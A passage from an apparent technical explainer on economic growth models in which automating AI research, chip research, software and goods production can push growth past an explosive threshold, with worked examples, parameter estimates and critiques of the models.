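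The spillovers only just exceed the threshold, so the explosion is slow. If technology 1 starts out growing by 2% a year and technology 2 by 4.3%, both become infinite after about 700 years. If both spillovers are 0.4 instead of 0.5, their product is only 0.16 and growth fades. If either spillover is zero, there is no feedback loop, however large the other is.

### Many technologies

With more than two technologies, the long-run effects can be arranged in a square table called the feedback matrix. The entry in row i and column j is ωij/βi, the long-run percentage rise in technology i from a 1% improvement in technology j. If every technology improves by 1%, multiplying by the matrix gives the improvements that follow, and each further multiplication gives the next round. Over many rounds, the improvements grow or shrink by an average factor per round equal to the largest eigenvalue of the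 matrix, also known as its spectral radius.

In the two-technology example, the spectral radius is the square root of 1.25, or about 1.12, because each round covers only half the loop. The threshold is the same for a network of any size:

| Spectral radius | If the number of researchers is constant | If the number of researchers grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Growth fades | Balanced growth |
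| Exactly 1 | Exponential growth | Double-exponential growth |
| Above 1 | Explosive growth | Explosive growth |

The threshold depends on all the technologies together, so checking them in pairs can miss explosive growth. Suppose three technologies each have a difficulty parameter of 1 and receive a spillover of 0.6 from each of the other two. For any pair, the product of the spillovers is 0.36, below the threshold of 1. But when all three improve by 1%, each gains 1.2% from the other two. The spectral radius is therefore 1.2, and growth explodes. Adding a technology that produces spillovers for the others but receives none from them leaves the spectral radius unchanged.

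### Why growth becomes infinite

As in the one-sector model, following an improvement around the loop suggests the right condition but does not prove it, because in an explosion nothing settles at a new level. A proof can start instead from how the growth rates themselves change. In the example with difficulties of 1 and 0.2, the equations imply

growth rate of g1 = 0.5·g2 − g1

growth rate of g2 = 0.5·g1 − 0.2·g2

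Either of these can be negative for a while. But if we give the first a weight of 0.3 and the second a weight of 0.7, they add up to

0.05·g1 + 0.01·g2

which is always positive. This sum is the growth rate of G = g1^0.3 · g2^0.7, a weighted average of the two growth rates. At least one of g1 and g2 must be as large as G, so G grows at a rate of at least 0.01·G. It therefore grows at least as fast as a variable that follows the one-variable equation with p = 2, and reaches infinity at a finite date. That can happen only if at least one of the technologies becomes infinite too.

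The weights work because their ratio, 0.7/0.3, lies between β1/ω21 = 2 and ω12/β2 = 2.5. A ratio between these two bounds exists exactly when ω12·ω21 exceeds β1·β2. In larger networks, the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result about matrices without negative entries, guarantees that suitable weights exist whenever the spectral radius is above 1 and every technology affects every other, directly or through intermediate steps. If some technologies are not connected in this way, the same argument applies to a connected group within the network.

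### Adding output and capital

Research also needs equipment, which the economy pays for out of its output. Capital can be treated as one more technology in the network. Ignoring depreciation, its growth rate is proportional to Y/K, and so to A^τ/K^(1−α), where τ is again the exponent on technology in goods production. Better technology speeds up capital growth and a larger capital stock slows it down, so the exponent 1−α plays the same role as a difficulty parameter.

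*Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025), an early presentation of the model, treats capital as one of the variables, so its proof does not have to assume that investment keeps pace with output. It puts the exponents of technology and capital into one matrix and states that the system explodes if an eigenvalue is above 1. With a single technology, this is the one-sector model's condition that the loop gain exceeds 1.

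To see how capital links the technologies, let τj be the percentage rise in output from a 1% improvement in technology j, and ξi the capital exponent in research on technology i. A 1% improvement in technology j eventually raises output and capital by τj/(1−α)%. Every 1% of extra capital then raises technology i by ξi/βi%. These effects form a second matrix, with entries

[τj/(1−α)] · [ξi/βi]

The first matrix describes technological feedback and the second economic feedback. Growth is explosive if the spectral radius of their sum is above 1. The second matrix has many more links than the first, because money from one industry can pay for research in any other. For example, better farm machinery can help pay for chip designers' laboratories even though it gives them no new ideas.

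The two kinds of feedback multiply each other's effects. Suppose two technologies each have a difficulty parameter of 1 and receive a spillover of 0.5 from the other. Let τ = 0.5 and ξ = 0.36 for both, and let α = 0.4.

With economic feedback alone, 1% more capital improves each technology by 0.36%. This raises output by 0.36% directly, and by 0.6% in total once the extra output is invested in more capital. The loop gain is therefore 0.6, and growth fades. Growth also fades with technological feedback alone, because each technology passes on only half of any improvement.

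With both economic feedback and spillovers, the first 0.36% improvement in each technology leads to another 0.18%, then 0.09%, and so on, for a total of 0.72%. Spillovers therefore double the additional capital that results from the original 1% increase, from 0.6% to 1.2%. Growth explodes because this is more than the original 1%. (The spectral radius of the combined matrix is 1.1, which counts the rounds differently but passes 1 at the same point.) If each technology passed on 90% of an improvement instead of half, spillovers would multiply the effect by ten, and growth would explode with a loop gain from economic feedback of little more than 0.1.

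### Earlier network models without explosions

Economists had already modelled innovation networks for other purposes, with assumptions that exclude explosive growth. In *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, Liu and Ma (2021) ask how a country should divide its researchers among fields. In their main model, the difficulty parameter is effectively 1 in every field, and the exponents on the knowledge each field draws on, including its own, add up to 1. The spectral radius is therefore 1, which Liu and Ma say "implies sustained and nonexplosive growth".

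Their law for technology also differs from the one used here. In theirs, the growth rate of knowledge depends on the logarithm of the flow of new ideas, so a tenfold increase in that flow adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. Under this law, growth would be only double-exponential even with a spectral radius above 1.

Liu and Ma use citations from more than 36 million patents to map the links between 131 fields. Medical science, computing and semiconductors are among the most central. To test whether citations reflect real spillovers, they use tax changes that altered the cost of research in particular fields. Innovation in a field responds to earlier innovation in the fields it cites, but not to innovation in the fields that cite it.

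This is good evidence that progress spreads through the network in the direction the citations indicate. It is much weaker evidence on whether the spillovers are strong enough for explosive growth, because Liu and Ma measure each link as a share of citations, and shares add up to 1 whether the total effect is large or small.

Ngai and Samaniego (2008), in *Research and Productivity Growth Across Industries*, do not require the exponents to add up to 1. They want to explain why productivity grows faster in some industries than in others, and they look for a path of balanced growth along which to compare them. If spillovers occur only within industries, such a path requires

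r · α/(1−α) < 1

in the notation used here, where r is the average return to research in the industries that make capital goods. In their model, research is as capital-intensive as goods production, so this is the requirement that the loop gain be below 1. They note that, once research uses capital, it isn't enough for balanced growth that ideas get harder to find. They had thus found a version of the threshold by 2008, but they studied only the economies below it, where long-run growth depends on population growth.

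Ngai and Samaniego also find from patent citations that spillovers are weaker between industries than within them. If so, technological feedback between industries may not matter much while people do the research. But AI can link fields without one borrowing another's ideas.

### How automation creates links

Suppose AI does a fraction fS of software research and fH of chip research. For now, let spending on chips be constant, so that the supply of AI labour is proportional to S·H, the level of software times the computing power that a dollar buys. With a constant number of human researchers, the growth rates are

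g_S = (S·H)^(fS·λS) / S^βS = H^(fS·λS) / S^(βS − fS·λS)

g_H = (S·H)^(fH·λH) / H^βH = S^(fH·λH) / H^(βH − fH·λH)

In the software equation, automation reduces the difficulty parameter from βS to βS − fS·λS, because better software now does some of the extra research that further progress needs. It also creates a spillover of fS·λS from chips to software, because better chips run more AI programmers for the same spending, even if chip designers discover nothing useful to programmers. Automation has the same two effects in the chip equation, where the spillover comes from software.

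The two-technology condition is now

fS·λS · fH·λH > (βS − fS·λS) · (βH − fH·λH)

When we multiply out the right side, the product on the left cancels. Dividing what remains by βS·βH gives

fS·rS + fH·rH > 1

The contributions of software and chips add together here, although the condition for two technologies normally involves multiplying terms. They add because both technologies help research only by enlarging the same pool of AI labour, and a 1% improvement in either enlarges the pool by 1%. If fS·rS is 0.6 and fH·rH is 0.5, neither loop alone would make growth explosive, but together they would because their sum, 1.1, exceeds the threshold of 1.

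### The threshold with four terms

In the full model, AI also produces goods and does research on general technology, A, which raises output from all inputs together. Companies spend a constant share of output on chips, so AI labour, Z, now grows with output as well:

Z ∝ S · H · Y

Y = A · K^α · [L^(1−fY) · Z^fY]^(1−α)

The simplest way to find the threshold is to add 1% to the supply of AI labour and calculate how much further AI labour that increase produces. The table shows this calculation for each kind of work.

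| Work that AI does | Long-run effect of 1% more AI labour | Further rise in AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| Producing goods | Output rises by fY%, which pays for more chips | fY% |
| Software research | Software improves by fS·rS%, so each chip does more work | fS·rS% |
| Chip research | Chips improve by fH·rH%, so each dollar buys more computing power | fH·rH% |
| General research | Technology improves by fA·rA%, which raises output and pays for more chips | fA·rA/(1−α)% |

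If these add up to more than 1%, the extra AI labour more than reproduces itself. Growth is therefore explosive if

fY + fS·rS + fH·rH + fA·rA/(1−α) > 1

The first term, for producing goods, is the only one without returns to research, because this part of the feedback doesn't depend on finding new ideas. AI labour has an exponent of fY·(1−α) in goods production, so 1% more of it raises output by fY·(1−α)% at first. The extra output then pays for more ordinary capital, which brings the total increase to fY%.

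The terms for software and chips are the same as in the single-technology conditions. The last term contains 1−α because general technology acts by raising output. A 1% improvement raises output by 1% directly, and by 1/(1−α)% in total once capital has accumulated in response. If AI does no software or chip research, the condition becomes that of the one-sector model, except that research here uses no capital apart from AI.

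We can also write the threshold as

[fS·rS + fH·rH + fA·rA/(1−α)] / (1−fY) > 1

When AI does half of labour's tasks in goods production, dividing by 1−fY doubles the feedback from research, so the three research terms need to total only slightly more than 0.5 for explosive growth. When AI does all of those tasks, any amount of automated research is enough.

Davidson and colleagues derive the four-term condition more formally. They assume that capital and chips wear out completely in each period, which makes both proportional to current output. Substituting this into the laws for software, chips and general technology leaves three equations, and a condition on the eigenvalues of these equations gives the threshold. The assumption is extreme, but the rate of wear does not affect the threshold.

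*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, describes the condition as increasing returns, meaning that each dollar the economy allocates to AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. In the equations, the condition is stated in percentages, and growth becomes explosive only if a 1% increase in AI labour eventually leads to a further increase of more than 1%. An economy below this threshold can still earn far more than a dollar on each dollar it spends on AI.

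If fY and fA are both zero, the sum can exceed 1 without affecting output, as in the earlier example of software and chips alone. If either share is above zero, output in the model becomes infinite along with software and chips.

### What the threshold takes as fixed

The condition assumes that the automated shares stay constant, so an economy below the threshold may still cross it as AI takes over more tasks.

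The shares of people, chips and spending that go to each use are also fixed. A company that moves half its chips from serving customers to research will make faster progress, but this changes only the constants in the equations, not the exponents that determine the threshold. As with the saving rate in the one-sector model, the threshold would change only if some share kept falling as the economy grew.

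Research in the 2025 version of the model uses only people and AI labour, and does not separately require computing power to run experiments. If computing power for experiments had its own exponent, the software term would shrink, as it did in the calculations for software research alone. Better and more plentiful chips would matter more, because they would speed up software research even where people still did the thinking.

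Finally, tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form (σ = 1) within each sector, so the automated shares can serve as exponents that stay constant as AI labour grows. If tasks are instead gross complements and the automated shares are fixed, the exponents on AI labour fall as it accumulates, and a sum that starts above 1 does not stay above 1. In their column, Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening" and consider such bottlenecks an important part of the economics of AI.

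## The multi-sector threshold with estimates for software, chips, general research and goods

To put numbers into the four-term condition, Davidson and colleagues use returns of 1 for software research, 5 for chip research and 0.32 for general research, and a labour share of 0.6. General research feeds back through output, so its coefficient is 0.32/0.6 = 0.53. Growth is then explosive if

fS + 5·fH + 0.53·fA + fY > 1

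The table shows the share of work AI must automate for growth to become explosive, assuming it automates the same share in each field named and none elsewhere.

| Fields that AI automates | Sum at full automation | Automated share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | 1 | 100% only reaches the boundary |
| Software research | 1 | 100% only reaches the boundary |
| General research | 0.53 | Impossible |
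| Chip research | 5 | 20% |
| Goods and general research | 1.53 | 65% |
| Software research and goods | 2 | 50% |
| Software research, goods and general research | 2.53 | 39% |
| Software and chip research | 6 | 17% |
| All four | 7.53 | 13% |

The row for goods and general research describes nearly the same economy as the one-sector model, where the threshold was 64%. Adding software research lowers it to 39%, and adding chip research lowers it to 13%. The rows without goods or general research give thresholds for explosive growth in AI labour, not in output.

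The shares need not be equal. If AI does all software research, the sum is 1, and any automation elsewhere raises it above the threshold. Davidson and colleagues simulate an economy with full automation of software research and 5% automation of everything else, which gives a sum of 1.33.

### Why chip research matters most

At the 13% threshold, chip research supplies about two thirds of the feedback. Software research and goods production supply 13% each, and general research supplies 7%.

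Chip research has this weight because its returns are 5, whereas an extra 1% of output buys only 1% more chips. Automating one percentage point of chip research therefore has the same effect as automating five points of goods production. Davidson and colleagues put this ratio at about ten in their column for general readers, but a ratio of nine or ten compares chip research with general research, not with goods.

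Each share refers to the work within one field. Thirteen percent of chip research is done by far fewer people than 13% of goods production, so the way to reach the threshold that requires automating the least work relies on a small industry. Because it relies on that one industry, the 13% figure depends heavily on one estimate, which comes from the history of Moore's law.

### Growth below the threshold

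Suppose AI does a share f of the work in all four fields, while the numbers of workers and researchers grow at the rate n. Without AI, output grows at 1.53·n in the long run: n from the additional workers and 0.53·n from the technology that additional researchers develop. With AI, output grows at

g_Y = 1.53·n · (1−f)/(1−7.53·f)

The factor 1−f is there because people do less of the work, so population growth contributes less. The denominator comes from the feedback. At f = 5%, 1% more AI labour leads to another 0.38%, then 0.14%, and so on, for a total of 1.6%. At f = 10%, each round is 75% as large as the one before, and the total is 4%.

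| Automated share in all four fields | Long-run growth of output, if n = 1% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 2.3% |
| 8% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 12% | 14% |
| 13% | 65% |
| 13.3% or more | Explosive |

The first two percentage points of automation add only about a quarter of a percentage point to growth, while going from 8% to 12% automation quadruples the growth rate. By this formula, growth reaches twice its original rate when AI does about 7% of the work. Davidson and colleagues get 8%, which they describe as most of the way to the threshold.

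These are the growth rates the economy would eventually approach if automation stopped at each level. An economy with 12% automation might take a long time to get close to 14% growth, so even a steep curve may not produce a sudden jump in the statistics.

### Other values for the returns to research

The software estimate is the least certain of the three. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the 90% intervals as 0.7 to 2.1 for image recognition, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

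The next table changes one estimate at a time.

| Estimates | Software alone | Software and goods | Software and chips | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rS = 1, rH = 5 | 100% only reaches the boundary | 50% | 17% | 13% |
| rS = 0.4 | Impossible | 71% | 19% | 14% |
| rS = 1.2 | 83% | 45% | 16% | 13% |
| rS = 1.8 | 56% | 36% | 15% | 12% |
| rS = 3.2 | 31% | 24% | 12% | 10% |
| rH = 2 | 100% only reaches the boundary | 50% | 33% | 22% |
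| rH = 1 | 100% only reaches the boundary | 50% | 50% | 28% |
| rH = 0 | 100% only reaches the boundary | 50% | 100% only reaches the boundary | 39% |

The value of rS determines whether software can explode alone, but it hardly affects the threshold for all four fields. The value of rH matters much more. If chips stopped improving, AI would need to do 39% of the work in the other three fields. With pessimistic values for both (rS = 0.4 and rH = 1), the threshold for all four is 34%, which is much higher than 13% but about half of what goods and general research require without software and chips.

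Errors in rA affect the threshold least. The estimate of 0.32 comes from productivity in the whole economy, which already includes the effects of better chips and software, so the model double-counts some progress, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. But even if general research contributed nothing, the threshold would rise only to 14%. If rA were 0.6, roughly the value after correcting for the falling average ability of researchers, the threshold would be 12.5%.

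### What the software estimates measure

Most of the evidence on rS comes from fields such as chess and image recognition, not from the companies that build the most advanced AI. The estimates also mostly track how much computing power it takes to train a system of a given ability, whereas in the model, better software lets a given stock of chips do more AI work. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether the returns are similar for the efficiency of training AI and of running it.

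They also warn that the estimates come from years when computing power was growing rapidly. Some inventions, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, improve performance mainly when developers use a great deal of computing power. If some of the gains attributed to software also required more chips, the true rS is lower than estimated. This error is less serious in the four-field model than in a model of software alone, because the supply of chips keeps growing.

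All the returns are estimated from research by people, and the returns for AI may be higher or lower. The model also measures AI labour by quantity. Chan and colleagues note that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, so the model could understate how much a more capable AI would add to research.

### Land and other fixed inputs

Suppose land and other inputs that can't grow earn 10% of income, while labour still earns 60% and capital earns 30%. If AI does all of labour's tasks in goods production, 1% more AI labour raises output by 0.6/0.7 = 0.86% in the long run instead of 1%. The coefficient on general research falls from 0.53 to 0.32/0.7 = 0.46. The threshold for all four fields rises only from 13.3% to 13.7%, because the terms for software and chips don't change. Taking the 10% out of labour's income instead of capital's gives almost the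 same result.

The fixed factor matters more when the feedback has to run through output. It raises the threshold for goods and general research together from 65% to 76%. Automating all goods production is no longer enough on its own to reach the threshold. AI would also have to do about 31% of general research, 14% of software research or 3% of chip research.

This calculation includes the fixed factor only in goods production. A shortage of energy or sites for chip factories would slow the growth of AI labour directly, and the same 10% could then matter more.

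### Equipment and experiments

Davidson and colleagues leave ordinary capital out of research. For chip research alone, this makes their threshold too low, since AI can't replace a laboratory. With the 60% weight on thinking that Forethought assumed, the coefficient on fH is 3 instead of 5.

When AI works in all four fields, however, the equipment helps the loop along. Let AI do a share f of the work in each field. Then 1% more AI labour raises output by 1.53·f%, which buys 1.53·f% more equipment for chip research. Equipment has a weight of 40% and the returns are 5, so chips improve by a further 5 × 0.4 × 1.53·f = 3.07·f%. The whole sum is now

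1 + 3 + 1.53 + 3.07 = 8.6

times f, and the threshold falls from 13% to 12%. Money from the rest of the economy pays for part of the research, and AI doesn't have to do that part.

Computing power for experiments has a similar effect. If experiments get two thirds of the weight and researchers one third, as in the earlier calculation for OpenAI, software can't explode on its own at an rS of 1. But better chips and higher output supply more experiments as well as more AI researchers, so the threshold for all four fields drops to about 9%.

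In Davidson and colleagues' simulated economy, the same change has the opposite effect, lowering the sum from 1.33 to 0.88, just below the threshold. Full automation of software research now contributes one third instead of 1, and the extra experiments make up for only part of the loss. AI would have to do a little over 6% of the work in the other fields, instead of 5%, to reach the threshold again. All these figures assume that researchers and experiments combine in Cobb-Douglas form.

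### What 13% of tasks means

In their column, Davidson and colleagues define the automated share as the share of tasks "that used to be performed by workers". The baseline is the economy in which economists measured the labour share and the returns to research. Tractors and assembly lines don't count towards the 13%, because the 40% of income that doesn't go to labour already reflects them.

Older automation of research is a harder case. Chip designers have used computers for decades, and those computers have improved along with the chips. Suppose computers had been doing 10% of chip research all along, and their contribution grew by 35% a year, as fast as chip technology. People's contribution grew by 7% a year, so total research effort grew by

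0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 35% = 9.8%

a year. The true returns are then 35/9.8 = 3.6 instead of 5, and the threshold for chips alone is 28% instead of 20%. But computers already do 10 of those 28 percentage points. The remaining 18 points are exactly 20% of the work that people still do. The error in the returns and the omission of the older automation cancel out, so only the tasks that AI has taken over since the measurements count as progress towards the threshold.

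By this definition, AI may already be part of the way to the threshold. At Anthropic, AI wrote a few percent of the approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. Chan and colleagues also report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If fS were 26% throughout the industry, AI would need to do 11% of the work in the other three fields to reach the threshold. If fS were 80%, it would need to do only 3%.

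Neither figure directly measures fS. In the model, a task's weight is its share of researchers' wages before automation. Writing code was only part of a researcher's job, and people order more code when it becomes cheaper, so AI's share of the code can be much larger than its share of the tasks. The 26% is probably a better guide, though work that has to wait for a supervisor can't expand freely as AI labour becomes more abundant. A company at the frontier is also a poor guide to the rest of the industry.

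Davidson and colleagues write that the automated share is observable and that the preconditions for explosive growth "may already be in motion". For now, the share can be observed only through proxies like these. Even a rough estimate of the share for chip research, where each percentage point matters most, would be more useful than another estimate of how much code AI writes.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) helps to show how little we can infer from the 13% about growth in any given year. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and output grows by 15% a year. In Cobb-Douglas terms, that fall in labour's share means AI has automated a quarter of labour's tasks in producing goods and services, nearly twice the 13%. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than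 half a percentage point to growth by 2030.

### Responses to this kind of model

Published criticism has mostly addressed the whole family of models rather than these estimates. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) discusses the model of Davidson and colleagues, among others, and objects to treating feedback as continuous. A better AI system or chip takes time to design and build, and it can't help produce its successor until it exists, so improvement comes in rounds. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total at that date is also finite, however large the improvements get.

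The value becomes infinite at a finite date only if the rounds shorten quickly enough for their total length to be finite. Rounds of one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on add up to two years, but the total for rounds of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on is infinite, even though these also shrink towards zero. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers could keep shortening the rounds indefinitely.

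If he is right, once the lag in making and installing chips stops shrinking, an economy above the threshold has double-exponential growth instead of explosive growth. The inequality still separates growth that accelerates from growth that doesn't. But at the 13% threshold, two thirds of the feedback passes through chips, where each round takes a long time.

Ord's second objection, in the opposite direction, is that a model in which software only becomes more efficient describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence. He regards such a model as something of a lower bound, since developers could also make AI more intelligent whenever that was the better use of their effort.

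In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that standard growth theory allows explosive growth and that AI's capabilities are already exploding. But they think the other conditions for explosive economic growth are unlikely to all hold. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes. Firms would need buyers for the extra output and reasons to invest. Cyberattacks by AI must not destroy too much value, and automated research must make technology itself grow explosively. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline.

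The condition about spending affects the 13% figure most directly, because that figure relies on the Cobb-Douglas assumption that people spend a constant share of their money on each task however cheap it becomes. If they instead spent a shrinking share on the tasks AI does, an economy with 13% automation would drop back below the threshold unless AI kept taking over new tasks.

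## How soon growth explodes after the threshold is crossed

The thresholds in the earlier sections do not specify when growth explodes. The date also depends on how fast technology is already improving, as in the one-variable equation. In Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's model of past automation in the United States, the explosion is slow. Forecasters disagree widely about speed. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts in which AI adds from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade.

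### An overnight jump in automation

Davidson and colleagues simulate an economy with no AI automation until AI takes over a share of the work all at once. The automated shares then stay constant. When the automation happens, software is improving by 110% a year and chips by 37%.

| Share of work that AI takes over | Sum of the four terms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in every field | 0.75 | No explosion, but output ends up doubling every year |
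| 15% in every field | 1.13 | Explosion after about 16 years |
| 20% in every field | 1.51 | Explosion after about 9 years |
| 100% of software research, 5% of everything else | 1.33 | Explosion after about 6 years |

(The running text of *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* swaps the 16 and the 9, but the caption of its figure has them the right way round.)

The economy that automates all of software research explodes first, although its sum is lower than that of the economy with 20% automation everywhere. The sum measures only the eventual feedback, however long it takes. Timing depends on which technologies are already moving fast. By the law for technology, software growth speeds up at the rate

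growth rate of g_S = λ·g_E − β·g_S

where g_E is the growth rate of research effort. Since the returns to software research are 1 in this simulation, λ and β are equal, and the calculations here set both to 1. An improvement of 110% a year is a continuous growth rate of 0.74. With 20% automation everywhere, research effort in software grows at about 0.86, so the growth rate of software rises by about 12% a year at first. With full automation of software research, effort grows at 1.13 and the growth rate rises by about 39% a year.

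Output also grows much faster than usual during the 16 years before the explosion. With 15% automation, the supply of AI labour grows about 3.5-fold in the first year. If ordinary capital keeps pace with output, as Davidson and colleagues assume, output immediately starts growing by about 23% a year.

### What makes these explosions fast

The result for 10% automation differs from the previous section's long-run growth of 5.6% for the same automated share because the two assume different growth in research effort. The previous section assumed that the number of researchers grows by 1% a year. With returns of 1, software can improve by 110% a year without AI's help only if research effort also grows by 110% a year. Output can keep doubling every year only if additional people or research spending sustain that growth. Over sixteen years, research effort would increase about 140,000-fold.

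The same growth in effort also makes explosions above the threshold happen sooner. If the number of human researchers stopped growing on the day of the jump, the explosion at 20% automation would still happen according to the equations, but it would take roughly twice as long to arrive.

Davidson and colleagues also run a variant that starts from lower growth, and the explosion comes later. The equations imply that halving all the starting continuous growth rates, including those of research effort, doubles the time to every date. Software would then initially improve by 45% a year and chips by 17%, and the waits in the table would become about 12, 18 and 32 years.

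In the simulation, AI labour starts out equal to human labour, so the jump in automation doesn't change the amount of work done on the first day. If the economy already had a hundred times as much AI labour as human labour, 15% automation would immediately double research effort in every field (100^0.15 ≈ 2), and the explosion would come sooner.

The two investment rates are 41% and 25% of output. Even the lower one is more than ten times the share of US output that goes to information-processing equipment. Lower rates would mean fewer chips and less equipment, and so slower research at every date. But the simulation also fixes how people and chips are divided between uses, which biases it toward slower growth, since companies could move chips into profitable research.

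Tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form (σ = 1), so AI labour that triples every year can keep raising output while people still do 85% of the tasks.

### How GATE connects computing power to output

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) drops the overnight jump, the fixed investment rates and the assumption that σ is 1. The model, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, follows the world economy from 2025. Each year, an imaginary planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, chip research and software research. The planner also divides computing power between training AI and running it. It makes these choices to maximize the total value of present and future consumption, discounting the future by 5% a year.

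Chips and software improve by the same law as before, except that research effort is measured by spending. In the default settings, 1% more spending on chip research eventually improves chips by 1.8%, and 1% more on software research improves software by 0.44%. These returns are lower than the 5 and 1 that Davidson and colleagues use, mainly because *GATE* assumes that 1% more money buys only about 0.35% more research labour.

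The product of software efficiency and physical computing power is called effective compute. More effective compute in training lets AI do more kinds of task. Let C be the effective compute used in training, adjusted for the gains from letting AI run for longer on hard tasks. The automated share f stays at 10% until C reaches a starting level, C0, and then rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase:

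f = 0.1 + 0.15 · log10(C/C0)

AI can do every task once C reaches about 10^36.5 computing operations, almost a million times C0. This estimate comes from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and the plausible range runs from 10^33 to 10^41. If it is off by a factor of a thousand in either direction, full automation could come years earlier or later.

Once AI can do a task, computers can supply "digital workers" for it. Output is

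Y = A · K^0.35 · X^0.65

where X combines the labour in all tasks, human and digital, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. General technology, A, stays constant. With unlimited digital workers in the automated tasks, the remaining tasks still limit X. If people can move freely into those tasks, the limit is L·(1−f)^(−2.54), where L is the number of workers. If they can't move, it is L·(1−f)^(−1.54).

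| Share of tasks that AI can do | Highest possible X/L if people can move | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 21 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 350 | 35 |

Once capital has caught up, output rises in proportion to X. If the automated share went from 30% to 50% in five years and people could move freely, the rise in output's limit alone would allow growth of about 19% a year. Growth this fast requires automation to keep advancing, because if the share stayed at 50%, output would approach its limit and then grow only as fast as the number of workers.

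GATE cannot produce an explosion in the strict sense used here. Once AI can do everything, machines and digital workers can accumulate together, which leads towards exponential growth as in Y = A·K. The model also puts upper limits on chips, software and the heat that computers can release. *GATE* explains that letting general technology improve in response to research would produce hyperbolic growth for many parameter values. Consumption would then have no upper bound, and the planner's problem would be hard to solve. Epoch AI's researchers call growth in this model explosive when it exceeds 30% a year.

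### The main run

In the default run reported in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), world output grows by 23% in 2027. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when AI can do roughly 50–70%. These shares include tasks that AI could do but people still do.

Growth takes off early partly because the planner can pool the world's computers. The model starts with about 10^28 operations a year of computing power for running AI, 200 times as much as the largest training run used. Training compute has to grow about 230-fold before the automated share begins to rise, so the planner could get most of the way there without new chips by using a year's worth of existing computing power for a single training run. Real companies compete for those existing chips and use many of them to serve customers.

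The planner also spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, or 24% of world output, whereas major AI companies spent about $200 billion in 2024. Potlogea and Ho's explanation is that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI could eventually do their work. If full automation were worth $50 trillion a year, achieving it six months earlier would be worth $25 trillion, before any discount for the delay.

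They take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but admit that the model may omit something investors can see. The model's planner knows exactly how much computing power each task requires and counts every benefit to society as its own. The model also assumes that digital workers can replace people in physical work without robots. Each of these assumptions makes early investment look better than it would to a company. The early growth depends on that investment, so the dates are much less reliable than the finding that partial automation can greatly raise growth.

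Potlogea and Ho themselves think growth of 23% in 2027 is extremely unlikely. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, warns against treating its results as precise forecasts. It reports that growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the usual 3% a year, and that even under conservative assumptions there is enough computing power to automate most tasks within two decades. The model assumes that enough computing power will eventually automate any task.

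### What slows GATE down

Building quickly is expensive in the model. For ordinary capital, the extra cost rises with the square of the amount added, so doubling the stock in a year costs one and a half times the normal price. For chips the cost rises much more steeply, because chip factories take about two years to build and depend on specialised suppliers. With the default values, increasing the stock of chips by 50% in one year costs nearly four times the normal price, and doubling it costs ten times. About 30% of chips also wear out or fail each year. The main run includes these costs, and growth still takes off early.

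Three optional frictions slow the model further:

- **Unshared gains from research.** Companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they do less of it. The setting that Potlogea and Ho use divides the effect of research spending by ten. Epoch AI calls this method quite conservative, because it lowers the benefit to society along with the benefit to companies.
- **Uncertain investors.** The planner sees a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks, and finds out only as training runs grow.
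- **Workers who can't change tasks.** People whose work AI takes over do not move to the remaining tasks, which gives the lower limits in the table above.

The research friction barely changes investment in 2025. Adding uncertainty lowers it from 24% to about 15% of world output, still far above actual spending. With all three frictions, output grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and growth passes 30% only around full automation. Getting from 40% to 100% takes 10,000 times more training compute, so the frictions could considerably delay 30% growth even if they don't prevent it.

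This test covers only the frictions that Epoch AI included, which leaves out slow adoption by firms and the time needed to build robots. Other omissions make the model underestimate growth. Software research in the model depends on spending, so a software explosion on existing chips is impossible unless the whole economy grows implausibly fast. The model also assumes that AI does not improve general technology.

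### Whether people would stop saving

People have less reason to save when they expect to be much richer soon, but in the fully automated economy that Trammell and Korinek describe, saving doesn't fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating. If wear is ignored, the interest rate in that economy is A, the yearly output of one machine.

Their argument is about how people spread consumption over time. Suppose that an extra dollar of consumption is worth c^(−η) to someone who already consumes c. The higher η is, the faster extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Let people discount the future at the rate d, and let R be what a dollar saved today has grown to after t years. People have no reason to move a dollar from one date to the other when

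c0^(−η) = e^(−d·t) · R · ct^(−η)

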